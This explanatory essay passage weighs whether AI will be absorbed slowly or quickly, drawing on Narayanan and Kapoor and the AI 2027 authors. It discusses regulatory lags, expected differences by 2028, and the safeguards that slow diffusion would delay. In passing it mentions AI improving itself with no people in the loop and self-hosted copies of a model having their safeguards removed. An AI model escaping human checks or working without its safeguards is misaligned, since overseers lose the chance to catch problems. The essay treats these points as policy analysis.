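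AI doesn't remove most legal barriers. Better software wouldn't have made Massachusetts accept dental therapists or protected the maker of Bendectin from lawsuits. Companies can use AI to prepare applications to regulators faster, but if they all do, the queue may grow. If an agency can review 100 applications a year and receives 150, it will have a backlog of 200 after four years, and the newest applicant will wait two years. The agency could use AI too, if the law allows it and the agency isn't too cautious. Governments can also change rules quickly when they want to, as the US did with Medicare's rules for video appointments in 2020.

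Finally, anything that helps good practices spread faster can do the same for bad ones, such as prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. If millions of doctors took advice from the same few models, a mistaken recommendation could spread as fast as a correct one. Hospitals would therefore have good reason to spend time checking the advice before following it.

Past lags are a poor guide to how long people will take to hear of a new method or learn the basics, because AI directly addresses those causes of delay. They are a better guide to delays from trials with long follow-up, new buildings, legal liability and decisions that need many people's consent. An average such as 17 years mixes both kinds of delay, so it shouldn't be used to forecast either.

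### What each side expects by 2028

The two sides expect similar things in the short run. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. They agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, as industries become convinced it is reliable and build new ways of working. They also thought the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things.

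Slow absorption in 2028 would be weak evidence for either side. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, so they could see a fairly ordinary 2028 and still expect a sudden change a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view would be wrong if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They think a laboratory can't build such a system alone, because the system would need long experience of the real world.

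The earliest differences should appear inside the laboratories. The expectations in this table follow from each side's arguments, since neither side has given figures for most of them.

| By the end of 2028 | If absorption is slow | If absorption is about to be fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | AI does most defined tasks, but people still set the pace | AI runs most of the research, and progress speeds up sharply |
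| Ordinary firms | Use grows, but few firms reorganise | Firms built around AI begin to take customers from older ones |
| Installing AI | Each workplace still needs months of human work | AI does most of the work of fitting itself in |
| Medicine and other risky work | Formal approval sets the pace | Staff rely on AI well before their institutions approve it |

Some of these measures would be easy to misread. A laboratory could report that AI does 99% of its tasks even if the remaining 1% takes up half of the time. The number of users will probably rise whether society absorbs AI quickly or slowly, so it can't show which is happening. More useful measures would be the time from starting to install an AI system to using it regularly, tracked in the same industry each year, and the share of that time spent on approval rather than technical work. If capable AI shortened the technical work but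 the total time hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look right for that industry.

### Time to adapt, and slow safeguards

If absorption is slow, people have time to find out what goes wrong. A faulty sepsis tool in a few hospitals does limited harm, and other hospitals learn what to check. Workers can retrain, courts can decide who is liable, and governments can change the law before AI controls anything vital. Narayanan considers the human bottleneck a good thing because whenever work has to wait for a person, someone can notice a problem. He thinks this protection could fail if AI improved itself in a loop with no people in it, and he would rather regulate that process than the amount of computing power a company uses.

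But safeguards are practices too, so anything that delays good practices can delay them. A monitoring system for AI agents costs money now and prevents accidents that nobody will see, much like Lister's antisepsis. Staff may tick off a safety review without doing it, as they did with surgical checklists. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but in Derek Thompson's summary they also point out that new technologies usually go through a period of chaos before safety rules catch up, as American coal mining and meatpacking did.

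The benefits of AI depend mostly on the typical user, but its dangers may depend on the fastest attacker and the slowest defender, because attackers don't have to wait for institutions. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in hospital software needs no budget, staff training or legal review, while the hospital may need all three before it installs a fix. If 95% of 1,000 hospitals installed the fix within a month, that would be very fast by the standards of the earlier sections, but 50 hospitals would still be open to attack.

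This is one reason the joint statement in Asterisk generally favours spreading AI through the economy, so that defenders learn to use it. Its signatories also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. Kapoor and colleagues prioritise resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

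Resilience is also the defence that lags like those of the past would delay most, because it requires thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies to change what they do. Safeguards built into the AI need only a few companies to act, and each company can add them for every user of a hosted model in its next update. But people who run their own copies of a model can remove its safeguards.

If AI research speeds up inside the laboratories first, slow absorption elsewhere would give society much less time to prepare than it seems to. Outside institutions might still be learning to supervise one generation of AI while the laboratories were already using a far more capable one. Both sides of the debate in Asterisk agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and they want companies to tell the public about new capabilities and safety incidents quickly. A regulator that needs two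 years to write a rule has to know what is coming in order to start on time.
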